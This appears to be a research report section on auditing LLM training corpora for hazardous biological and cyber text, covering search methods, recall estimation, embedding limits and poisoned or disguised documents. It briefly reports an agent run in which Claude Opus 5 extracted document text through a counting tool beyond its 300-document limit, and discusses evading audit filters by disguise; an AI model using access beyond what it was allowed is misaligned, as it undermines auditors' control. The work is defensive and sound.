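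Three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, produced seven distinct findings. The largest was a set of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3% of the corpus, that had passed FineWeb2's filters. To check the findings, a native speaker labelled documents from each one, mixed with random documents, without knowing where any came from. In six findings, 53% to 100% of the documents were defective, compared with 8% of the random ones. In the seventh, a group of supposedly machine-translated pages, only 7% were defective, so Šuppa and colleagues did not accept it.

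Four simpler methods each selected 300 documents by a fixed rule and showed the model the beginning of each one. The best method selected documents whose language was uncertain, and it led to four confirmed rules for $1.03, while each agent run led to two or three. Even a random sample was enough to reveal the machine-generated pages, since they made up about 16 of every 300 documents. Unlike the simpler methods, the agent also measured how common each defect was and explained why the filters had missed it.

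Hazardous text would be much harder to find this way. The agent's smallest finding covered 0.12% of the corpus, or about 32,000 documents, while the hazardous documents in the invented corpus make up 0.001%. All seven rules relied on stored information such as web addresses, detected languages and counts of obscene words, and a dangerous protocol may have no such marker. Šuppa and colleagues measured only precision, so nobody knows how many defective documents the rules missed.

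An agent may be more useful for finding gaps in the developer's filtering. Two of the confirmed findings involved Czech text labelled as Slovak. A filter that chooses its keyword list by language label could apply the wrong list to such documents.

The auditor would need to control what the agent can read. The document-counting tool could also return pieces of the documents' text, which did not count towards the limit of 300. In an additional run, Claude Opus 5 obtained text this way in three queries, and Šuppa and colleagues later blocked such queries. In an audit for hazardous material, the same flaw could put dangerous passages into unprotected logs.

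### Keywords, embeddings or a classifier over everything

Published audits that use embeddings to look for biological or cyber hazards in a training corpus are hard to find. The closest precedent seems to be a keyword search for chemical weapons. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The indexing took less than 0.1% of the computation used for training.

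A search for 17 chemical names from a book on chemical weapons returned about 3 million matches in English. The most common were widely used substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, and most of those mentions probably had nothing to do with weapons. But some rare names closely tied to weapons synthesis also appeared many times in other languages, and an English-only search would have missed those matches.

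Keyword search is the better choice when the hazard has a distinctive name, a CVE number or a known passage of text. It covers every indexed document, gives exact counts and is fast enough for an auditor to try many terms. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an earlier index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 that answered every query in under two seconds.

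Embedding search is more useful when people describe the same thing in different words, or when the developer's own filter used keywords. For example, it could find a hazardous passage written in everyday language that the keyword stage in *Deep Ignorance* let through. But it depends on the reference documents, so it may miss a kind of hazard that none of them resembles.

Running a classifier over the whole corpus suits scattered material because nobody has to guess which clusters matter. It makes most sense if several audits can share the cost. After the one-off labelling run for *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, a researcher could select a new subject with a query that took less than 15 minutes to write. Running a large language model over a whole corpus would be much more expensive. Šuppa and colleagues measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents when the model received only the first 400 characters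 of each. At that price, labelling 400 million documents would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $8,200 for the 2.4 million in the chosen clusters. A classifier would still produce many false alarms, and if it were trained on the same examples as the developer's filter, it would probably miss many of the same documents.

Some developers may prefer to classify only a sample. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "data safety report card" that combines classifier scores on a sample with counts of harmful phrases in the corpus. This could give a fair picture of common problems such as hate speech, but a chart of the scores would not show hazardous documents as rare as those in the invented corpus.

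An auditor who has the resources to use more than one method should run the keyword and embedding searches separately before combining the results. Hazardous documents that only one search finds show what the other tends to miss, and the overlap between the two sets of results can help estimate how many hazardous documents both missed.

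## Estimating how much was missed

In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched about 40,000 documents concerning a train accident near San Francisco until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, explains that the searchers had not anticipated how differently people would describe the same event. For example, the railway's side wrote about "the unfortunate incident", and the victims' side about a "disaster". Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that the searchers had little sign of how much they had missed, because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. They add that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

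An auditor who searches a filtered corpus has the same problem. They can count the hazardous documents they found, but recall also depends on how many they missed.

The direct solution is to read random documents until enough hazardous ones turn up, then check how many of those the search had found. In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), Roitblat says about 400 are enough to estimate this share within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The invented corpus has 4,000 hazardous documents among 400 million, so finding 400 at random would mean reading about 40 million, which would take one person more than 300 years. The practical methods either give only an upper limit or rely on assumptions that are hard to test.

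### What an empty sample allows

Suppose the auditor reads *n* random documents and finds nothing hazardous. If the prevalence is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

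$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. For any such result, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

If the auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds no hazardous ones, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 120,000 hazardous documents in the whole corpus. If there were that many, only one such sample in twenty would contain none. That doesn't make 120,000 likely, and the auditor can't tell from this sample whether the corpus contains 120,000 hazardous documents, 4,000 or none.

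To bring the limit down to 1,000, the auditor would need to sample 1.2 million documents and find no hazardous ones. Reading that many would take ten years at one document a minute. In the invented corpus, a sample that large would contain about 12 hazardous documents on average, so the auditor would almost certainly learn that the corpus fails this standard.

Grossman and Cormack give somewhat higher limits than the rule of three. When a sample of 1,600 documents contains none of the documents sought, their limit is 0.23% rather than 0.19%. Their figure fits a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% equally between the two ends of the range and gives a limit of about 3.7/*n*. With a sample of 10,000 documents, this would raise the limit from 120,000 missed documents to about 148,000, so an auditor should state which version they used.

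A language model can label 1.2 million documents much faster than a person. At the price that Šuppa and colleagues measured for the first 400 characters of a document, it would cost about $4,100. The weak point is then the labeller's own recall. If the labeller catches a share *r* of the hazardous documents it processes, the chance that a random document is both hazardous and flagged is *rp*, and the limit becomes

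$$p\approx\frac{3}{r\,n}$$

Mendu and colleagues labelled harmful web pages with a GPT-4o prompt that had a recall of 0.79. If a labeller with that recall found nothing hazardous in a sample of 10,000 documents, the corpus could still contain up to about 152,000 hazardous documents. With the recall of 0.23 that they measured for Gemma 2 27B, it could contain up to about 520,000. Neither recall was measured on biology or cyber text, and recall would probably be lower if the labeller received only the first 400 characters of each document.

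The formula assumes that experts check every flag, so that false alarms don't count as finds. Veterinarians make a similar assumption when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) notes that vets usually treat surveillance as free of false positives, because they follow up each positive result until they confirm or reject it. It also notes that no amount of sampling can prove a disease absent, so vets choose a "design prevalence" and test whether the disease is at least that common. An auditor should likewise choose a limit before sampling.

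Experts also miss documents they should flag. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which the recall of human reviewers ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. If reviewers with that average recall found nothing hazardous in a sample of 10,000, as many as about 200,000 hazardous documents could still remain. Specialists with a clear written definition may do better, but an auditor can only find out by adding known hazardous documents to the ones they review.

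### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already use this kind of test when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents. Roitblat introduced the term "elusion" for the share of rejected documents that are relevant. In his version of the test, the reviewer chooses the highest elusion they would accept, works out the sample size, and reads that many randomly chosen rejected documents. The search passes only if none of them is relevant.

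At 98% confidence, this takes a sample of about 390 documents for a maximum of 1% and 39,119 for a maximum of 0.01%. The 0.01% maximum is the strictest in Roitblat's table, but it would still allow up to 40,000 hazardous documents in the hypothetical corpus.

If the sample contains a relevant document, Roitblat recommends adjusting the search and drawing a new sample. If an auditor does this repeatedly, one of the samples will eventually contain no relevant documents by luck. If the prevalence is exactly at the limit and the data has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is about 51%. The auditor should report every attempt and make the later samples larger.

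In a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, a court-appointed special master worked with the two sides on an order that required elusion testing of one company's emails, according to the law firm Sidley. The company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, according to the special master's decision, published by FindLaw. At that rate, about 490 relevant documents were missed. The 95% upper limit for two finds is a rate of about 6.3/*n*, or roughly 1,550 missed documents.

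e-Discovery Team argues that courts can tolerate such uncertainty because the law requires only a reasonable effort. It also quotes the information scientist William Webber, who says it is "very difficult to place a reassuring upper bound on a very rare event" by random sampling. That difficulty matters more for hazardous text, because one missed protocol could do far more damage than one missed email.

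Low elusion can also make a useless filter look good. In Grossman and Cormack's example, 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, so a review that finds none of them has an elusion of only 1%. Similarly, if 1 in 100,000 documents in a corpus was hazardous before filtering, a filter that removed nothing would have an elusion of 0.001%.

To judge the filter, the auditor has to compare what it missed with what it removed. Suppose the developer's filter discarded 4 million documents, and the auditor reads 2,000 of them and finds 18 hazardous ones, which implies that the filter removed about 36,000 hazardous documents. If the auditor's only evidence about the remaining corpus is a sample of 10,000 documents with no hazardous ones, up to 120,000 hazardous documents could remain, and the auditor can only claim a recall of at least 36,000/156,000, or 23%.

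Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling documents from both piles together and not telling the reviewer which pile each one came from. A reviewer who knows that a filter has already approved a document may be less likely to call it hazardous.

### Sampling suspect clusters separately

Dividing the corpus into clusters allows the auditor to sample more heavily where hazardous text is likely. This is called stratified sampling. The auditor draws a separate random sample from each part of the corpus and scales each result by the size of that part:

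$$\hat H=\sum_{s}N_s\,\frac{x_s}{n_s}$$

Here *N*ₛ is the number of documents in part *s*, *n*ₛ is the number the auditor read, and *x*ₛ is the number of those that were hazardous.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Read | Hazardous | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 suspect clusters | 2 million | 20,000 | 40 | about 4,000 |
| Everything else | 398 million | 20,000 | 0 | 0 to 59,700 |

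The estimate for the suspect clusters is fairly precise, at about 4,000 hazardous documents with a 95% interval of about 2,900 to 5,400. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rest of the corpus, which the search did not flag and which could contain up to 59,700 more. An auditor who reported only the first estimate would leave out this possibility.

Sampling 40,000 documents evenly from the whole corpus could put a lower maximum on the total than the stratified sample does. With 4,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, such a sample would have a 67% chance of containing none. The maximum would then be 30,000, but the auditor would have no hazardous documents to examine. The stratified sample provides 40, which prove that the filter let some through and may help the auditor find out why.

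The auditor must draw the documents at random from the suspect clusters. If the auditor instead reads the 20,000 documents closest to the reference documents, they will probably find more than 40 hazardous ones, but they can't scale that number up to the rest of the clusters.

Vets also concentrate on the animals most likely to carry a disease, which Meletis and colleagues call risk-based sampling. They sometimes also use assumptions about risk to calculate the result, which can change it greatly. Suppose the auditor divides the other 398 million documents into 18 million about biology or computing and 380 million about everything else, then reads 18,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second and finds nothing hazardous. Without further assumptions, the limits are 3,000 hazardous documents in the first group and 570,000 in the second.

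If the auditor assumes that hazardous text is at least 100 times rarer outside biology and computing, the limit for the 380 million documents falls from 570,000 to about 630, even though the auditor has read no more documents. Vets can base such ratios on years of records about which farms had infections, but auditors have no comparable history for training data. They should therefore report the limit both with and without the assumption.

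### Planting test documents

An auditor can also test a search by adding hazardous documents to the corpus and checking how many of them the search finds. If the auditor adds 200 and the search finds 190, the measured recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. If the same search found 3,000 hazardous documents that were already in the corpus, the estimated total is 3,000/0.95, or about 3,160, so the search missed an estimated 160.

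This works only if the planted documents are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the planted documents are all scientific papers, but half of the real hazardous documents are forum posts, and the search finds only 40% of those posts. The search's actual recall is then 67.5%, and the corpus contains about 4,440 hazardous documents instead of 3,160. The auditor should plant documents in every format and language that the corpus contains and report the recall for each.

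The auditor should take the planted documents from the test part of the reference set, and must keep them and any closely related documents out of the search queries. The auditor should add the planted documents only to the auditor's own copy of the corpus, since a later training run might otherwise include them.

Planting documents in the corpus is more useful for testing a search than a filter. A filter that scores one document at a time gives a document the same score whether or not it is in the corpus. But in a search, a planted document has to outrank many harmless ones, and a reviewer who has just read 300 harmless virology papers has to notice it.

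This also measures the combined recall of all the steps, which can be much lower than the recall of any single step. If the auditor opens clusters containing 95% of the hazardous text, retrieves 90% of the hazardous text in those clusters, and uses a labeller that catches 80% of the hazardous text it processes, the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 68%. Grossman and Cormack make the same calculation for legal review, where three steps with 70% recall each would together find only 34% of the relevant documents.

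### Comparing two independent searches

Biologists use a related method to count animals. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, traces the method to Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who estimated the number of plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s. Researchers now apply it to overlapping lists of patients or accidents. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* uses it to estimate how completely researchers have found the studies on a medical question, and an auditor needs a similar estimate for hazardous documents.

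Suppose a keyword search finds 300 hazardous documents and an embedding search finds 200, of which 60 are the same. The embedding search found 60 of the keyword search's 300, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the hazardous documents, its 200 finds imply a total of 1,000:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{300\times200}{60}=1{,}000$$

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of documents each search found, and *m* is the number both found. The two searches found 440 different documents, so they missed about 560. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result to reduce bias in small samples. For these two searches, Chapman's version gives 991, with a 95% interval of about 810 to 1,170.

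That interval covers only chance. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method, which apply to an audit as follows:

- Both searches must cover the same version of the corpus and use the same definition of hazardous text.
- The auditor must be able to recognise when both have found the same document.
- Neither search may depend on the other's results.
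- Every hazardous document must have the same chance of being in each set of results.

The auditor can arrange the first three, but the last is almost never true of text. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 hazardous documents are clearly written and 600 are obscure. The keyword search finds 60% of the clear ones and 10% of the obscure ones, while the embedding search finds 40% and about 7%. The searches still find 300 and 200 documents, but about 100 now appear in both sets because both searches tend to find the clear ones. The estimate falls to 600, although the total is still 1,000. Documents that neither search can find, such as deliberately disguised text, have no effect on the estimate.

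The estimate can also be too high. If keywords mostly find text with technical names and embeddings mostly find descriptions in everyday language, the two sets of results will overlap less than they would by chance. A third search helps check for this, because the auditor can then apply the formula to each pair of searches, as the Norwegian study did with two different pairs of registers. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one pair doesn't meet the formula's conditions.

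### Recall figures for published filters

O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that the keyword list had a recall of 98.02% on the main test set of 9,782 proxy documents. These documents were unusually easy for the list to catch because all of them were either papers from the collection that supplied the keywords or rewritten versions of those papers.

The list also flagged more than half of the harmless test documents. Its precision on this test was 58%, which means it flagged about 73% of all the documents. A list that flags this much specialist text is likely to have high recall on it.

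When O'Brien and colleagues added the labelled web pages, recall rose slightly, to 98.21%. The list had already flagged all of those pages, which would explain the rise and means that it isn't evidence that the list also works on the web. If the list caught 9,588 of the original test documents and all 1,027 of the added proxy pages, its recall would be 10,615/10,809, or 98.21%.

They conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. This is plausible for scientific papers, but the test doesn't measure how much hazardous text on the web contains fewer than two of the keywords. To find out, someone would have to sample the roughly 375 million pretraining documents that the list didn't flag. Even if a sample of 10,000 contained no proxy documents, there could still be about 113,000 among the 375 million.

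Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar problem with their test documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. A classifier could do well on these answers and still be unable to recognise a hazardous passage in an old forum thread or a badly scanned manual.

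The prompted classifier had the best F1 on this test (0.96), but when Chen and colleagues added it, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. The rise may be noise, since the scores they give for their chosen filter have a margin of ±0.4 points. Even so, the top-ranked classifier should have helped to lower the score. They suggest that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples.

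An F1 score also doesn't determine recall. A classifier with an F1 of 0.96 could have a recall as low as 92%, if its precision were perfect. The classifier that Anthropic's team chose had an F1 of 0.94, so its recall could be as low as 89%, and that lower bound holds only for the synthetic test.

### Extremist text in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimated how common extremist text is in Dolma, an open English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. They drew 200,000 random documents and had four language models label each one under three definitions of extremism, one each from the British government and the researchers J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid. A fourth prompt combined the three, asking whether a document met any of them. GPT-4o mini then rechecked everything the models flagged, always using the combined definition. The table gives the number of documents each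 model flagged, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | British government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

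The raw counts differ by a factor of seven. Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under the prompt that included all three definitions, which suggests that it was not applying the definitions consistently. The recheck narrowed the range to between 150 and 286.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition. She classified 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech. The others included news reports, angry but non-extremist political writing, and posts about local politics that she couldn't judge without more context. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or 1 in 2,000, contained extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma's non-code sections would include 2.5 million such documents.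 Allowing for a tenfold overestimate, they claim only that there are hundreds of thousands of them.

They call this a lower bound because they had no convincing way to check for false negatives. Rechecking every rejected document was impractical, and they thought a small random sample would reveal little about something so rare. Their table shows that the models missed relevant text. Under Berger's definition, Llama found 286 documents that passed the recheck, while Gemma found 217 with its broadest prompt, so Gemma must have missed at least 69 that GPT-4o mini would have accepted.

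The same table shows that a two-search estimate can be far too low when the searches are not independent. Gemma's labels under Schmid's definition can be counted as one search and its labels under the British definition as another. The first search found 157 documents that passed the recheck and the second found 150, with 135 in common, so the estimated total is 157 × 150/135, or about 174. Llama alone found 286. Gemma's two searches agreed mainly because the same model had labelled the same documents under similar definitions.

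Nikolaev and Mattheis may have given up too early on estimating false negatives. If Mattheis had read 3,000 of the documents that Gemma rejected and found nothing extremist or hateful, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 200 missed documents in the sample. Reading them would have taken perhaps 50 hours if the texts were short, and would have turned a lower bound of about 100 into a range of roughly 100 to 300. The same effort would achieve much less for text as rare as the hazardous documents in the invented corpus, where a random sample of 200,000 would contain only about two.

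## Disguised text and text that embeddings represent badly

An audit can miss a hazardous document for three reasons. The embedding may poorly represent ordinary text, such as a scanned page or a long report. An outsider may have disguised the text and planted it on a website for crawlers to collect. A data supplier or the developer may have concealed it to pass the audit.

A random sample can catch both badly represented text and planted text, because the selection of documents doesn't depend on the embedding. But this works only if the labeller, whose recall may be much lower on badly scanned pages than on clean ones, recognises the text as hazardous.

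If the developer draws the sample, it can leave out whatever it wants to hide. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a complete list of the stored documents, using random numbers generated after the developer has fixed the list. The auditor also needs proof that the listed documents are the ones the developer used for training.

### Hazardous passages in long documents

As the earlier farming report showed, a single embedding dilutes a short hazardous passage in a long document. How much depends on the passage's share of the text, *w*. If the passage takes up 300 of the report's 8,000 tokens, or 3.75%, and its embedding *h* is again at right angles to the farming embedding *a*, averaging the parts gives the report a cosine with *h* of

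$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}=\frac{0.0375}{\sqrt{0.0375^2+0.9625^2}}\approx 0.04$$

This score is too low to stand out. If the embeddings of the invented corpus's 400 million documents pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, about 14% of them, or 56 million, would score higher by chance.

If the report is on a related subject, so that *a* and *h* have a cosine of 0.5, its score rises to about 0.53. But the same report without the hazardous passage would score 0.50, so the auditor could hardly tell the two apart. Real embedding models can have the same weakness, even though they don't simply average. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high similarity may reflect the overall subject of two texts and not the details in one part.

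Smaller pieces make the hazardous passage much easier to detect. If the auditor cuts the report into pieces of 512 tokens, with a new piece starting every 256 tokens, at least 278 of the 300 hazardous tokens fall into one piece, and its cosine with *h* is at least 0.76. Cutting the invented corpus this way, at 1,200 tokens per document, would produce about 1.9 billion pieces. Their embeddings would take 5.8 terabytes instead of 1.2, and the embedding model would have to process most tokens twice.

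More pieces also mean more harmless ones that can outrank the hazardous passage. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a million web passages to SciFact, a much smaller test collection, reduced the share of relevant documents in the first ten results by roughly 20%. Very small pieces can also lose their meaning, as when a list of quantities is separated from the paragraph that explains it. An auditor might therefore embed the corpus twice, once in small pieces and once in larger ones.

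Multi-vector models go further and keep one vector for every token. They match each query token *i* with the most similar token *j* in the document and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

Harmless text elsewhere in the document doesn't lower this score. However, storage grows with the number of tokens, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes. At 128 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, the invented corpus would need about 120 terabytes, while the 2.4 million documents in the suspect clusters would need about 0.7 terabytes.

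### Languages, formats and slang

A search can also miss short documents if the embedding model's training data contained little similar text. Clustering won't reliably group such documents together, because clusters reflect subject much better than format.

To check how well the embeddings match text across languages, the auditor can translate 200 reference passages and count how often the original is among the ten nearest neighbours of its translation. If this happens for only 60% of the Turkish translations, for example, the search needs queries written in Turkish. A good average over many subjects can still hide poor results on a few. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrieval models have blind spots for particular entities, so a model that handles most of virology well might do badly on one virus. The auditor should therefore test each subject in the written definition.

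Tables lose their meaning when splitting a document separates the numbers from the column headings, which the auditor can prevent by repeating the headings in every piece. Scanning errors break words into fragments, which harms both keyword and embedding searches. If the developer kept the original images, the auditor can run better text recognition on them. Otherwise, the auditor can separately sample documents with a high share of unrecognisable words. Crawlers can also damage the text they extract from web pages. In Dolma, Nikolaev and Mattheis found conversations that had lost the breaks between posts, so several people's messages looked like one text.

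For code, embeddings are better at finding snippets for the right task than snippets that work. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested this with 939 queries on 4,694 code snippets. The best model ranked a working snippet first for only 33% of the queries, but its first ten results always included one. BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by shared keywords, ranked a working snippet first for 6% of the queries and in the first ten for 42%. An auditor looking for attack code should therefore retrieve many candidates and let experts judge them. Ten results won't be enough in a web corpus, which has far more near matches.

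Slang is hard to detect because the embedding of a coded word may mostly reflect its ordinary meaning. Labellers can also miss the coded meaning. Nikolaev and Mattheis describe the extremist texts in their sample as very hard to work with, partly because of coded language, although one of them specialises in such speech. People who know a community can supply its terms, but the terms change.

### The limits of fixed-size embeddings

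An embedding has the same number of entries however much the text contains, and this restricts which groups of documents a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved one such limit. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query must score all *k* above all the others, with a gap of at least 2*γ*. The queries for any two sets must then be at least 2*γ* apart. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many queries at that distance, so

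$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With 400 million documents and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 77 dimensions for sets of ten documents, 675 for sets of 100 and 5,795 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings researchers commonly use have about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 invented profiles and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first 100 results, while BM25 got almost all of them there.

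Several later papers dispute that the number of dimensions explains this failure. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, showed that if the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be arbitrarily small, 2*k* dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or 2*k* + 1 with cosine similarity. S and colleagues point out that LIMIT, where *k* is 2, therefore needs only five dimensions. They attribute the failure to the unfamiliar kind of text instead. Fine-tuning on similar data raised the share of correct profiles in the first ten results from about 1% to 40%, and from 40% to 98% for a multi-vector model. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% by fine-tuning, but they trained on different attributes from those in the test, which makes the task harder.

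If the gap is tiny, a small change to a document could reverse the ranking. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, therefore asked how many dimensions the largest possible gap requires, and found that the number is proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*), which grows slowly with the size of the corpus. Wang and colleagues calculate, in the conference version of their paper, that the largest possible gap approaches 1/√*k* in a large collection. For sets of 100 documents this is 0.1, so no number of dimensions could provide the gap of 0.2 assumed above.

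Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether poor retrieval was due to the stored embeddings or the queries. For each question in 20 datasets, they used the known answers to calculate a query vector that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. Recall was above 95% on nearly all the datasets. Models that had to produce the vector from the question's text rarely exceeded 50%.

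None of this shows that a search for hazardous text will fail. The theorem is about returning every possible set of documents without error, while an auditor wants one particular set, can use hundreds of queries to find it, and can accept thousands of harmless results. Weller and colleagues also say they can't predict which types of combinations a model will fail on. The replies don't show that the search will succeed either, because an auditor can't use a good query vector without knowing how to find it.

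Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned two models on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which questions often share few keywords with the correct documents. The models had a recall of 96% and 98% on the questions they had trained on, but 15% and 25% on new ones. An auditor who fine-tunes an embedding model on the reference documents could see a similar drop, and would notice it only by testing on documents held back from training.

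### Planted and concealed text

Embedding models and text classifiers respond to patterns in text, so people can deliberately mislead them into scoring hazardous text as harmless even though a reader could still use it. An outsider who wants to plant such text must also get it through the developer's crawling and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text an outsider tried to add to a randomly chosen crawled page would have about a 0.13% chance of reaching a filtered training corpus.

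Text meant to spoil training data has already reached public web datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, and found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. Ordinary quality filters are a weak defence. Of the code samples from one tool, 66.5% contained made-up facts or other defects, but 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The study doesn't show how often anyone plants hazardous text, because the text it traced was wrong rather than dangerous.

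Disguise makes a recall figure measured on ordinary text too high. If a share *s* of the hazardous documents is disguised, the actual recall is

$$R=(1-s)\,R_{\text{plain}}+s\,R_{\text{disguised}}$$

Suppose a search finds 95% of plain hazardous documents but only 10% of disguised ones. If a fifth of the hazardous documents are disguised, the search finds 78% of them overall. The auditor can measure recall on plain text but has no good way to estimate the share of hazardous documents that are disguised, which may also rise once suppliers learn how the audit works. The auditor should therefore report that the 95% applies only to undisguised text.

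### Checks that make a miss less likely

Searching with several embedding models helps if they fail on different documents. Suppose three models each find 80% of the hazardous text. If their misses were independent, together they would find 99.2%. If half of each model's misses were documents that all three missed, they would find only about 90%. Models from different developers, trained on different data, are less likely to share weaknesses, but models from several developers did poorly on LIMIT. Each extra model requires embedding the whole corpus again.

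Keyword searches fail in different ways than embeddings do, so they remain useful alongside them. The auditor can also check where documents came from. If one supplier's files contain far more unreadable text than similar files from other suppliers, that supplier's files are worth sampling more heavily, even if no search flagged them. This check is less informative for a website with millions of authors.

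The auditor can also review outliers, such as documents far from every cluster centre or documents that two embedding models place among very different neighbours. If just 1% of the invented corpus were outliers, that would be 4 million documents, so the auditor would have to group them by source or format and sample each group. This review won't catch text that someone has disguised to look ordinary. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that some documents can't be the nearest neighbour of any query. That can happen when a search compares dot products of embeddings with different lengths. If every embedding has length 1, searching with a document's own embedding will always find that document, but the auditor still needs a reference document similar enough to it to use as the query.

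The auditor can also keep the embedding model, queries and thresholds secret until the developer has finalized the corpus, so that a supplier can't keep adjusting documents until they pass. This protection is partial, because text that evades detection with one model may evade it with another, and a supplier can learn something about the method from each audit result. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, so the auditor could publish the method afterwards and use a different model next time.

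The auditor can measure how much these checks help by testing them on a harmless stand-in topic, such as beekeeping. A separate team takes a few hundred passages and prepares each one in several forms: plain text, a translation, a table, a bad scan, part of a long report and, under controlled conditions, a disguised version. The auditor then plants them like any other test documents and compares the recall for each form. If recall drops from 95% for plain text to 60% for scans, the scanning must be the main cause, because the passages are the same. Weller and colleagues made a similar comparison when they replaced the items in a small version of LIMIT with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39%.

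Using a harmless topic also avoids the need to produce dangerous text that is hard to detect. But the results may not carry over to the real hazard. Beekeeping has fewer near misses than virology, so the search may find it more easily, and the labeller may recognise a garbled passage about hives but not one about a laboratory method. The test also covers only the disguises the team thought of, and a supplier with more time may have found others.

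## Checking the audited corpus against the trained model

Outside auditors rarely get to search a developer's training data. Developers worry about exposing private information and trade secrets, and a copy of the corpus could leak. An auditor with full access still has to show that the model learned from the corpus they searched and nothing else.

### Querying a corpus without reading it

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a test of one workaround for the access problem. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the research group EleutherAI, which hosted a private corpus of more than 200,000 documents. The corpus was mostly ordinary web text, but it included a non-public dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute with a lot of information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory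 syncytial virus (RSV). These three were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous biological agents.

The evaluator searched for the three agents without reading the corpus:

1. The evaluator studied mock data with the same structure as the real data.
2. They wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data.
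5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

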